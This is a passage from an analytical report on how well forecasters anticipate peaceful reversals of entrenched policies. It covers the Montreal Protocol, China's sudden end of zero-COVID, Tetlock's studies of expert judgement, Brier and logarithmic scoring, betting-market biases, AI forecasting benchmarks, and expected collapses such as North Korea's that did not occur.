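Grundmann's factors explain the outcome better than its timing. Five companies in four countries dominated world production well before 1985. American firms had already lost their aerosol business, and DuPont had identified several substitutes by 1980, yet the talks still produced no limits. The ozone hole and DuPont's announcement were new developments that should have sharply raised a forecaster's estimate. Some doubt was still reasonable because the European Community was resisting in 1987.

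The size of the surprise also depends on the question. A binding protocol on CFCs by the end of 1987 was fairly likely, since governments had already planned a conference to adopt one. A 50% cut was harder to foresee, because DuPont had asked for much less. An agreement by mid-1990 to end production entirely was the least likely of the three, and the one Benedick's gambler would have refused to bet on.

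### A modest first step by a few countries

The ozone case may be a weak example of an abrupt reversal. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the 1987 agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and thinks that later revisions made it effective. Countries with few or no CFC factories gave up little by signing. Barrett describes the starting conditions as unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, the benefits of preventing it greatly exceeded the costs, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements.

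Accounts differ on how ready those replacements were. Benedick says that nearly all uses had no replacement in 1987, while Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* credits advances in substitutes with making political action easier. Both can be right, because chemists had identified promising compounds that nobody was yet selling in volume. A forecaster who knew only about the products on sale would have thought a phase-out harder than it was.

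Governments nonetheless took a risk. Industry had warned that limits would endanger nearly $400 billion of capital investment worldwide. As DeSombre noted in 2000, negotiations began under uncertainty about the damage to the ozone layer and the cost of preventing it. Britain had resisted strong limits for years, but within a few years of signing it was pressing for a complete phase-out.

The objection is largely right about the signing in September 1987, when governments agreed to halve their use of a group of CFCs over twelve years and the United States had already banned the largest use at home. The case is stronger if it covers the whole change from 1987 to 1990, because the European Community and Japan went from opposing strong limits to agreeing to end production. But no government depended on CFCs to stay in power, as South Africa's had depended on apartheid. The case is most useful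 for estimating the chance of reversal when a few large producers can profit from the replacement, a condition that most proposed treaties on climate and arms do not meet.

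## Habits of judgement that favour continuity: the end of China's zero-COVID policy

Few people made numerical forecasts of the reversals of the 1980s and earlier, so research into why people thought them unlikely has to rely on essays and recollections. Expectations about the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022 are better documented, because banks needed a reopening date for their growth forecasts and several forecasting platforms ran questions on the reopening.

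Under zero-COVID, the government tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, snap lockdowns and long quarantines. The policy lasted nearly three years, well short of the ten years needed to count as entrenched under the definition used here. But it was Xi Jinping's signature policy, and he seems to have abandoned it within about ten days.

On 10 November 2022, soon after a Communist Party congress gave Xi a third term, the leadership approved twenty measures that relaxed some rules. Protests against lockdowns spread to many cities on 26 and 27 November, after an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people. On 7 December the government let people with mild infections recover at home and ended most testing requirements (BOFIT, *China abandons zero-covid policy*, 2022). Quarantine for arriving travellers, the last major control, ended on 8 January 2023 (Semafor, *China to open up travel in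 January, ending last major zero-COVID curb*, 2022).

The change was peaceful in the sense used here, but many people died in the outbreak that followed. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, cites an official count of nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in about five weeks, which he thinks is a fraction of the true toll.

### What forecasters expected, and when

Goldman Sachs published the clearest probabilities. In September it thought reopening was unlikely before the second quarter of 2023 (Al Arabiya, *Goldman cuts China's growth forecast for 2023 as COVID-zero policy remains*, 2022). On 17 November its economists gave a 30% chance of reopening before that quarter and a 60% chance of reopening during it (Shan, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Hui Shan repeated the 30% estimate in an interview during the protests (Lee, *Goldman Sachs Predicts Early End to China's Zero-COVID Policy*). The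 bank did warn that the exit might be "forced and disorderly" (Gordon, *Amid protests over lockdowns, Goldman Sachs warns that China's exit from COVID-zero*, 2022). It raised the 30% estimate to 45% only on 4 December, three days before the policy changed (Gordon, *China's relaxed COVID restrictions suggest it will reopen sooner than expected*, 2022).

Most other banks and consultancies gave only a date. Bloomberg surveyed economists in early November (Taipei Times, 2022) and again just after the protests (Bloomberg, *Economists see faster reopening in China as Covid curbs ease*, 2022). Oxford Economics forecast reopening in the second half of 2023 in *Which way to the (Zero-Covid Policy) exit for China?* (2022), and again ten days later in *A choppy outlook for China heading into a likely H2 2023 reopening*. An economist at UBS's wealth-management arm expected it slightly earlier, by mid-2023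 (Caixin, *China to Fully Reopen by Mid-2023, Top UBS Economist Predicts*, 2022). The exception was Mark Mobius, a veteran emerging-markets investor, whose forecast investingLive (2022) reported. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 51 people answered RyanBeck's question *When will China end Zero-COVID?* (2022).

| Forecaster | Before the protests | After the protests began |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 30% before April 2023 (17 Nov.) | 30% (27 Nov.), then 45% (4 Dec.) |
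| Economists surveyed by Bloomberg | Almost half of 23 chose Q2 2023, seven Q3, two 2024 | Seven of 16 chose Q2 2023, four Q1 |
| Oxford Economics | Second half of 2023 (21 Nov.) | Second half of 2023 (1 Dec.) |
| UBS wealth management | – | Full lifting in Q3 2023 (1 Dec.) |
| Morgan Stanley | Spring 2023 | Spring 2023 (5 Dec.) |
| Metaculus users | – | 25 January 2023 (question opened 1 Dec.) |
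| Mark Mobius | By the end of 2022 (28 Oct.) | – |

Nearly all of these forecasters expected the policy to end, but most put the end at least four months too late. When a question has a deadline, an error about timing becomes an error about whether the event will happen by then. In November, Goldman put the chance of an exit by the end of June 2023 at 90%, which gives a Brier score of 0.01, and the chance by the end of March at 30%, which scores 0.49. Spreading that 30% evenly over the weeks to the end of March would have put the chance of an exit by the end of 2022 at about 10%, which scores 0.81.

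The other banks' dates are harder to judge because a survey that asks for one period does not record how likely economists think the others are. An economist who thinks the second quarter of 2023 is the most likely time may still think there is a 20% chance of an exit by Christmas.

Many economists may also have been right about the government's plan. Pei thinks Xi was moving towards a gradual relaxation by 10 November and chose a sudden exit only around 27 November, when the protests forced a decision. If so, nobody could have discovered in mid-November that the policy would end in early December, because no one had yet decided that it would. Forecasters could still have allowed for the chance that something would upset the plan.

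Forecasters' scores also depended on what each platform counted as the end of zero-COVID. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China announce an end to its zero Covid policy* (2022) asked about an announcement by 31 December and relied on statements by national party officials. Its 188 forecasters gave a final probability of 4%, and the organizers ruled that no such announcement had been made. Metaculus decided that zero-COVID had ended on 26 December. A forecast of 4% has a squared error of 0.0016 under the first ruling and would have one of 0.92 under the second.

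Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2023, will the People's Republic of China (PRC) cease* (2022) was a clearer question, about ending quarantine for travellers from abroad. It opened on 4 November and closed as a "yes" on 7 January, when the crowd forecast was 95%. The accuracy ranking suggests that forecasters were slow to expect the change. The site uses Brier's original scale, from 0 (perfect) to 2, and its best participant beat the median by 0.72. The median forecaster must therefore have averaged at least 0.72, which is as bad as forecasting 40% every day for nine weeks.

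Metaculus users were four weeks late on a similar question, *When will China allow US travellers to travel without quarantine?* (sokolx, 2022). They could keep updating their forecasts after 7 December, so their smaller errors do not show that they were better forecasters than the banks.

### Extrapolating the recent past

The simplest reason to expect zero-COVID to continue was that it had continued so far. Laplace's rule of succession turns this reasoning into a number. If something has not happened in n past periods, the rule gives the chance that it will happen within the next m as

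m / (n + m + 1)

By the end of October 2022 the policy had lasted about 33 months, counting from the Wuhan lockdown. The rule gives it a 2/36 (5.6%) chance of ending within two months and an 8/42 (19%) chance of ending within eight. One participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site reasoned similarly, apparently about the zero-COVID question, and cut a forecast from 10% to 3%, judging two months a very short time for a reversal.

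Extrapolation became unreliable once the Omicron variant arrived, because it spread too easily for the old controls. A better reference class was the other places that had tried to keep the virus out. Australia and New Zealand stopped trying in 2021, and South Korea, Hong Kong and Taiwan relaxed their controls in the first half of 2022. By the summer China was the only one left. South Korea and Taiwan had waited for high vaccination rates, which China lacked among the elderly. Hong Kong had not waited. An outbreak there killed about 9,100 people in four months, mostly because few old people were vaccinated.

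Hong Kong had also just shown how quickly such rules can end. On 16 September, Good Judgment Open asked in *Before 1 January 2023, will Hong Kong cease to require travelers* (2022) whether the city would end its quarantine for travellers within three and a half months. The site closed the question nine days later because Hong Kong had ended the quarantine.

The habit had served forecasters well until the policy ended. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, compared its own forecast for 2022 with five others and found that they expected zero-COVID to stay for the time being. At the start of the year, the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* raised someone else's 80% forecast that China would keep its borders closed through June to 90%. These forecasts were right. Someone who bet every month from early 2020 that the policy would survive the month would have lost only once.

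### Treating stated resolve as a fixed trait

Xi defended zero-COVID in unusually strong terms. In March 2022 he told the party's top committee that "perseverance is victory". In May he said that the party's nature determined the policy, and called for a struggle against anyone who questioned it. It was natural to conclude that he would never abandon the policy. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances.

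Vows like these are weak evidence, for the same reason that Pretoria's denials were. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of dropping a policy within six months. If it would publicly defend the policy 95% of the time when it means to keep it, and 90% of the time when it is about to drop it, then hearing the defence lowers that chance only to about 19%.

The timing of the vows may even have been evidence against continuity. The party's top committee meets weekly, but the party published accounts of only three of its meetings in 2022, and Xi defended zero-COVID at all of them. Pei notes that each of these meetings came when events had raised doubts about the policy. A government seldom needs to defend a policy that nobody is questioning, so an emphatic defence can indicate that the policy is under strain.

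China's leaders sometimes vowed to keep the zero-COVID policy and retreated from it at almost the same time. Chen and Walsh (2022), in *China eases Covid measures, cutting quarantine and scrapping flight bans*, reported the November relaxation a day after leaders had promised to stick "unswervingly" to the policy. Goldman's economists gave more weight to the change of emphasis than to the promise, and saw it as a strong signal that the leadership was preparing to end the policy. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force was still promising that the policy would not change, about five days before Xi probably decided to end it.

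The vows also misled the many analysts who watched for preparations, such as vaccinating the elderly, and reasoned that without them the exit must be far off. Goldman argued this in September, and in November Oxford Economics thought the country was not ready. But Pei argues that Xi's vows had made preparation dangerous. A local official who stocked up on fever medicine or added hospital beds could seem to doubt the leader. The lack of preparation was therefore partly a result of the vows, and forecasters who counted both as evidence of continuity were counting some of the same evidence twice.

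### Asking "why would they?"

A forecaster who asks why a leader would abandon a policy usually finds the harms of change more easily than the harms of carrying on. In China, researchers at Fudan University had estimated that an uncontrolled Omicron wave would kill 1.6 million people. Change also carried a political risk. Asian Century Stocks' *Variant view* (2022), an investors' newsletter, quotes the argument that a compromise would teach the public that mass protests "are an effective means to win change".

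The costs of continuing zero-COVID were spread across thousands of local budgets. Between January and August 2022, local governments collected 7.4 trillion yuan and spent 14.4 trillion. Part of that gap was normal, because the central government always funds some local spending, but revenue from the funds that include land sales had fallen by nearly 27% from the year before. Pei estimates that zero-COVID added about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) to health spending that year, and thinks local governments paid most of it.

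Some of these figures were public, and others took time to compile. Outsiders could not see how much the figures worried Xi, or how much the October party congress had kept him from acting on them. Reported infections fell during the congress and quadrupled within weeks of it. The fall may have occurred because local officials tightened controls to avoid embarrassing the leadership, or because the health authorities under-reported cases.

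Pei's account benefits from hindsight. Omicron, falling revenue and public anger had been present since the spring, so a forecaster who relied on them alone might also have predicted an exit in May, June and July. Mobius did better by considering the timing as well as the constraint on the government. He thought China had no choice but to open up, and that the government would keep giving "lip service" to a policy it no longer enforced. But he was an outlier among many forecasters, and one success does not show that his method was better.

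Forecasters can correct for this by asking what would have to happen for the policy to survive. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* (2012), an essay by a participant in Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, gives an example. Participants had to forecast whether the United Nations would register more than 250,000 Syrian refugees by April 2013. Several of the essayist's teammates said 75%, although the count was rising by one or two thousand a day. They had not asked what could stop it from reaching 250,000, and it passed that number six months early. For zero-COVID to last until June 2023, the Chinese government would have had to contain a variant that it was already failing to contain, with less money and a public that had begun to protest.

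### Small chances, added up slowly or rounded away

Suppose a forecaster gives zero-COVID a 5% chance of ending within two months. At a constant rate, the chance over eight months is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. Many people raise their estimate much less than this when the period gets longer, a habit that Tetlock has measured among experts. Someone who says 5% for two months and 8% for eight implies only a 3% chance that the policy will end in the last six months, as if it became less likely to end with time.

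The same thing happens with separate causes. The exit that most economists imagined was an orderly one after the annual parliamentary meeting in March. Other routes included protests, a collapse of containment and a shortage of money. If three routes each had a 10% chance of ending the policy by the end of March, independently of each other, the chance that at least one would do so was 27%. A forecaster who thought only about the most familiar route would have said 10%. (Goldman did consider a disorderly exit, but its warning came with no increase in the 30%.)

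The published zero-COVID forecasts provide little direct evidence that forecasters raise their probabilities too little for later deadlines, because hardly any of them gave probabilities for two deadlines. Goldman Sachs did, and its figures rose steeply, from 30% for an end to the policy by March to 90% for an end by June.

Rounding is easier to find. A growth forecast has to assume some reopening date, and readers tend to round that assumption up to a certainty. On 5 December, FXStreet's *China inching toward reopening* (2022) still predicted that zero-COVID would remain the overarching policy for the time being, though it said this could change in the coming weeks. At about the same time, an economist at the bank Natixis said that markets should not expect a "big bang" removal of controls.

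Rounding a small chance to zero does the most harm when new evidence arrives. Suppose the protests were ten times as likely if the policy was about to end as if it was not. A forecaster who had put the chance of its ending at 3% should then raise that to about 24%. By the rules of probability, one who had rounded the 3% to zero would have to stay at zero. In practice people do abandon an estimate of zero, but usually late. Nine of the 16 economists in Bloomberg's second survey had brought their expected dates forward, yet most of those who gave a period still chose one that began months later.

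### When a possible change is in the news

All these habits lower estimates of change, but a vivid event raises them, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind (the availability heuristic). *Raising the forecasting waterline* credits Paul Hewitt, another participant in the tournament, with observing that forecasters could beat most of their rivals by leaning towards the status quo. Many of the tournament's questions came from stories then in the news, so the changes they covered seemed more likely than they were. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. Her party was complaining that it could not find enough official sponsors, but a shortage had kept its candidate off the ballot only once, in 1981, and she stayed in the race.

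By early November, rumours that officials planned to leave zero-COVID by March had set off a rally in Chinese shares. *Early zero-COVID exit would hurt economy in 2023* (2022) explained why Capital Economics doubted the rumours. Investors seem to have anticipated the exit sooner than economists did. Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index rose 30% between the start of November and 7 December, though share prices respond to many things and don't show when investors expected the exit. News reports can also exaggerate a possibility, as when the headline of Lee's article described Goldman as "predicting" an early end to which the bank gave a 30% chance.

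Hewitt's rule was therefore sensible advice in November 2022, but anyone who followed it did badly on this question. The essay gives another exception, a question about whether government forces would take the Somali town of Kismayo by November 2012.

The two pressures probably act on different policies. Platforms tend to write questions about changes that people are already discussing, and news coverage may push those estimates too high. When nobody is discussing a change, the usual estimate is close to zero, and often no one writes it down. Zero-COVID in November 2022 was closer to the first kind of case, and the Soviet bloc in 1987 was closer to the second. A record of good forecasts on popular questions is therefore weak evidence of how people judge policies that look settled.

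### What scoring rewards

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ greatly in how heavily they penalise carelessness about small probabilities. The table shows how much worse a forecaster should expect to score by stating a probability f instead of the probability p they believe. The difference is (f − p)² for the Brier score and p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) for the logarithmic score.

| Belief | Stated forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
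|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% for an event with a 5% chance carries the same expected penalty as forecasting 54% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first error is thirteen times as large. A forecaster who has limited time and is judged by Brier score therefore gains little by working out whether a reversal has a 1% or a 5% chance, although the second is five times as likely. The tournament used Brier scores, averaged over every day a question was open. When a reader of *Raising the forecasting waterline* urged forecasters to think in logarithms, its author replied that this mattered less under Brier scoring, because 99% was not much worse than 100%.

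Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events and were graded by the logarithmic score. Giving 1% instead of 10% to one event that then happened would worsen a contestant's average score by 0.032, about 5% of the score for answering 50% to everything. Under the Brier score, it would worsen the average by 0.0024, about 1% of the Brier score for answering 50% to everything.

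Most professional forecasters are never scored, and reputation may matter more to them. Zucker argues in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that an expert who warns of an unlikely event loses credibility at once, while the harm from missing it falls on everyone later. His example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who told her family in early February 2020 to plan for quarantine but was more cautious in print because she did not want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. Published forecasts can therefore be lower than the forecasters' actual beliefs. When they are, better reasoning would not raise them, but private, scored forecasts might.

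The logarithmic score can instead lead forecasters to overrate rare reversals. It penalises a confident miss so heavily that a cautious contestant who believes the chance is 1% may say 5%, accepting a slightly worse expected score to avoid a ruinous one.

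## What scored forecasts show about change and continuity

If the habits that made forecasters late to predict China's reopening were general, forecasts of change would be too low on average. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of forecasts that can test this, and most of the results show that, on ordinary political questions, experts expect more change than happens. The main exception is a study of national borders, in which forecasts of change were slightly too low.

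### Experts expected too much change

Over about two decades ending in 2003, Tetlock collected probabilities from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000, probably because each question called for three probabilities.

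Collins describes the usual format of the forecasts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. For economic growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. The middle outcome generally meant things stayed about the same.

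Tetlock compared the experts with rules that needed no knowledge of politics. The experts barely beat the rule of giving each of three outcomes an equal probability, and they did worse than the rule of predicting that the recent past would continue. Well-informed people from other fields did about as well as specialists, though Berkeley undergraduates did much worse.

Extrapolation could outscore experts because they predict change too often or because they predict the wrong changes, so this ranking does not show whether experts overestimate change. Steve LeCompte reports in his review of Tetlock's book that experts gave change too much probability, and that specialists did so more than outsiders. The error was largest among the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. Those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more likely to predict little or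 no change, and they were more accurate.

This is good evidence against a general tendency to underrate change, because the forecasts were numerical and Tetlock did not pick the questions after something dramatic had happened.

Scored forecasts are weaker evidence about entrenched policies, partly because of the question format. An expert with no opinion who splits the probability evenly among three outcomes, no change and two kinds of change, puts 67% on change. If things stay the same half the time, that is 17 points too high, even though the expert didn't think change was likely. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, also argues that hard questions and a short list of answers made random guessing look better. Experts would have done better on questions with obvious answers, and whether a seemingly permanent policy will last is usually such a question. Few specialists in 1980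 would have given even odds that the Soviet Union would still exist in 1985.

Most of the changes were also smaller than a reversal of state policy. For example, a governing party losing seats counts as a change under the question's definition.

In the same data, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner. Experts can overrate change on average and still underrate the changes they consider least likely. Suppose they give 100 possible changes no chance, and 15 happen, and they give another 100 a 50% chance, and 25 happen. Their average forecast is 25%, but only 20% of the changes happen, so they overrate change overall while underrating the changes they had ruled out.

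The 15% figure does not apply to entrenched policies, though. On questions with three possible outcomes, each outcome happens a third of the time on average. Even an outcome that an expert dismisses on such a question is far more likely than the dissolution of a state.

### How experts explained the reversals they missed

Tetlock also asked specialists in the late 1980s how long the Soviet Communist Party would hold power and how long white minority rule would last in South Africa. When he later went back to them, those who had expected the party to survive were especially likely to say that the hard-liners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and would have if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Those who had expected white rule to last tended to stress the coincidence that de Klerk and Mandela were leading their sides at the same time.

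Both explanations are plausible. If the outcome in South Africa did depend on who was president, as Hamill's view of Botha implies, a 30% forecast for the end of white rule by 1994 may have been reasonable. But Collins notes that almost none of the experts extended the same excuse to rivals who had predicted something that failed to happen. A specialist who thinks the coup almost saved the Soviet Union should also consider whether some of the collapses that people wrongly predicted almost happened.

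LeCompte lists seven such defences, including bad luck, an outside shock, a forecast that was right but early, and a mistake in the safer direction. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

Experts also learned too little from being wrong. When a forecast fails, the forecaster should lose some confidence in the view behind it, by an amount that depends on the probabilities stated beforehand. Foxes lowered their confidence by 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If confidence should have dropped from 70% to 40%, foxes would have dropped only to about 52% and hedgehogs to about 64%. Revising too little leads to further errors when reversals come in waves. Someone who barely revised after the Polish communists lost the election of June 1989 would still have underestimated the chance of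 a reversal in East Germany that October.

### Forty borders over 25 years

The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues is closer to the subject of entrenched policies because it covers matters that seldom change. In 1997, 34 forecasters, nine of them specialists, estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions within five, ten and 25 years. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 also estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, spending about a minute on each country.

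| Subject | Deadline | Share that changed | Average forecast compared with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 10% | 3 points too low |
| Borders and secession | 10 years | 13% | 1 point too low |
| Borders and secession | 25 years | 23% | 3 points too low |
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 2 points too high |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 years | 10% | about right |
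| Nuclear proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 6 points too high |

Forecasters gave border changes an average probability of about 7% within five years and 20% within 25. Both averages were about three points too low, so borders changed about one and a half times as often as forecast over five years, but only about 1.1 times as often over 25.

Forecasters could tell which borders were more at risk. On average, they put the chance of change within 25 years at about 40% for the nine borders that changed and about 14% for the 31 that did not. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.15. Predicting no change anywhere would have scored 0.23, and giving every border the true base rate, which nobody could have known in 1997, would have scored 0.17. Specialists did no better than other forecasters on borders but clearly better on proliferation, with an average score of 0.03 against 0.06.

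Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasts of border change were significantly too low only at five years, although their interval for 25 years, from one to five points too low, also excludes zero. Both intervals understate the uncertainty that comes from having so few events. An average forecast of 7% for 40 borders implies just under three changes in five years, and four happened. If every border had a 7% chance of changing, independently of the others, four or more would change about 30% of the time.

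One disputed case accounts for much of the gap between the forecasts and the five-year rate of change. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a war over their border from 1998 to 2000, and Tetlock and colleagues checked how the results would look if that border had not changed. The accuracy scores hardly moved, but the five-year rate falls from four in 40 to three in 40, or 7.5%, which nearly closes the gap. Other hypothetical outcomes widen it. The study also tested how the scores would have changed if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded. If all three had, 30% of the 40 cases would have changed within 25 years, and the forecasts would have been ten points too low.

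The cases were not independent either. Seven of the nine changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia.

### Forecasts of zero

About 65% of the forecasts in the study were zero. The answer sheet allowed only steps of ten points, and forecasters had to round down if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%, so an estimate of 4% became zero.

If the average belief behind those zeros was 3%, rounding down lowered the overall average by about two points, which is most of the shortfall in the border forecasts. Rounding up raised the average, because someone who believed 6% had to write 10%. Nobody can now recover what the forecasters believed. But proliferation forecasts on the same scale were too high, so the scale did not make every set of forecasts too low.

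The study is little help in correcting forecasts of rare events because it records both a 1% and a 4% chance as zero. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a continuous scale for future work.

### Longer deadlines

The study also tested whether people raise their forecasts enough when the deadline moves further away. Tetlock and colleagues took each five-year forecast and calculated what it implied for ten and 25 years at a constant yearly rate. A 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Actual forecasts differed from these compounded figures by eight percentage points on average, and from simple addition by ten. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years raised their forecasts by less than compounding requires. Proliferation specialists came closest to the compounded figures.

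The habit is real, but it does not explain the low border forecasts. The borders did not follow a constant rate either. If they had, 41% would have changed within 25 years, but only 23% did. The most fragile borders probably changed early and left the sturdier ones, like the regimes in the earlier example about hidden opposition. Between the five-year and 25-year deadlines, the average forecast rose by 13 points and the share of borders that had changed rose by 12.5, so the forecasts were too low by about the same amount at both deadlines.

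### How well the study fits peaceful reversals

The researchers asked only about proliferation in 1988 and did not ask about borders until 1997, nearly six years after the Soviet breakup. If they had asked about borders in 1988, the forecasts would probably have looked much too low, because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within five years. Forecasters in 1997 remembered those breakups, which may have raised their forecasts.

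Many of the changes were also violent. Russia used force against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine from 2014, and Azerbaijan retook territory from Armenian forces in 2020. South Sudan seceded in 2011 after a referendum, but under a settlement that ended a long civil war. Few if any of the nine changes would meet this report's definition of a peaceful reversal, so the border result is evidence about how people judge change in general.

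The nuclear declarations fit the definition better. India tested a bomb in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power for 24 years, until it tested five more in May 1998. Pakistan followed within weeks. No war forced either country to do so. Forecasts on these questions were about right or too high. Three countries aren't much evidence, but they are as relevant as the border shortfall and suggest the opposite.

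In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the less expert group would have scored better. Similarly, people who dismiss an unlikely reversal will look like the better forecasters in every year without one, whether or not their estimate was too low.

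### Tournaments and the lesson of the status quo

The Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project's training warned forecasters against overpredicting change, in line with Hewitt's rule of leaning towards the status quo. This training was one of the things that separated good forecasters from bad ones. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found that the better ones also knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests.

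One of Tetlock's earlier experiments suggests why the warning was needed. Around the time of a Quebec referendum on secession, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Their probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes. After the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1 again, the foxes did not return to their original answers, and their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario raised its estimated probability more if it involved change than continuity.

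The advice to list every route by which a policy might end can lead forecasters to overestimate the chance that it will, because they tend to assign each route too much probability. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of ending the policy and a forecaster gives each of them 8%, the estimated chance that at least one does will be 22% instead of 14%. A forecaster who uses this method should compare the total with a base rate before believing it.

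Tournament results also come mostly from questions with short deadlines. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters, the project's best performers, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. He also said that forecasters in his earlier work found it very hard to do much better than chance on five-year questions, and that those who managed it still did not beat simple extrapolation. The long-range study is a partial exception, but its authors deliberately chose subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of doing well.

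Leaning towards the status quo does little harm on short questions. A policy with a 2% chance of being reversed each year has only a 0.5% chance of being reversed within three months, and rounding this to zero barely affects the Brier score. Over ten years the chance is 18%. A forecaster who learned to lean towards the status quo on three-month questions and did so just as strongly on a ten-year question would make a serious mistake, and a tournament would not reveal it.

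### Prices in betting markets

Bettors also pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a tendency economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers studied millions of starts in American horse races and found that bettors lost about 61% of the money they bet on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer, and about 5.5% on favourites. Markets on news events show the same bias. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found in 2025 that people who bought contracts for less than ten cents on Kalshi, an American exchange, lost more than 60% of their money.

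Each of these contracts pays a dollar if the event happens. A 60% loss on contracts priced at five cents means the events happened about 2% of the time, not 5%. A low price on a startling political change is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Long deadlines probably make this worse. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if some policy ends within ten years costs five cents but is worth two. Someone who bets against the event pays 95 cents and, if right, earns five cents over ten years, which is less than a savings account would pay. Few traders have any reason to correct the price, so a long-dated market price of 5% is little help in telling a 1% chance from a 5% chance, which a forecaster of reversals needs to do.

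### AI forecasters

In 2026 AI systems matched top human forecasters on standard questions. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

A model could match people on these questions and still judge reversals badly. About half of ForecastBench's questions ask whether a figure in a regularly updated dataset, such as a share price or an economic indicator, will be higher on a later date. Extrapolation is often the best method for such questions, and a system that relied on it too much would lose little on the others. Suppose that one question in 20 concerned a policy with a 10% chance of reversal, and the model put the chance at 2% each time. Its average Brier score would be worse by about 0.0003, a sixtieth of the gap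 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

Testing a model on past reversals is difficult because its training text contains what happened next. A model asked in 2026 to estimate the chance, as of 1988, that the Berlin Wall would fall within two years cannot give an answer unaffected by text describing its fall. Hindsight affects human experts too, but Tetlock had recorded their forecasts in advance. An equivalent test for AI needs questions about whether entrenched policies still in force will be reversed by deadlines years away, and enough questions that several reversals are likely.

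## Reversals that were expected and did not happen

The changes in Eastern Europe, South Africa and colonial Africa are famous because they happened. Choosing cases in hindsight leaves out reversals that people expected but that did not occur.

*The unbearable lightness of foresight* (Miller Center, 2024) quotes a 1966 joke in which the economist Paul Samuelson made the same point about share prices, that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Checking only the five recessions would show a perfect record, because the four false alarms appear only in a list of the predictions.

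| | Reversal came | No reversal came |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts expected it soon | India's independence in 1947 | North Korea's collapse in the 1990s |
| Few experts expected it soon | East Germany in 1989 | Most entrenched policies in most years |

Books about the failure of experts take nearly all their examples from the bottom left of this table.

### Communist governments that survived

North Korea lost its Soviet aid in the early 1990s, its founder Kim Il-sung died in 1994, and a famine followed. To people who had just watched communist governments fall in Eastern Europe, North Korea's seemed likely to be next. The South China Morning Post reports that in 1994 a Russian expert expected the founder's son, Kim Jong-il, to lose control within two years.

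American expectations are better documented, in the declassified papers that Wampler (2006) edited and introduced in *North Korea's Collapse?*. David Straub, a former diplomat, recalled that officials and experts who visited the embassy in Tokyo gave the North Korean regime between a few months and two years. The CIA convened a panel on the question in late 1997, and most members doubted that the country's "current, deteriorating status could persist beyond five years". Kim Jong Il was still in power five years later, in 2002, and he ruled until he died in 2011, when his son succeeded him.

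The panel's view is hard to score, because knowing that a majority had doubts doesn't give us a probability, and because a regime can also escape a deteriorating status by reforming. If the panel meant a 60% chance of collapse by 2002, its Brier score was 0.36, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 10%.

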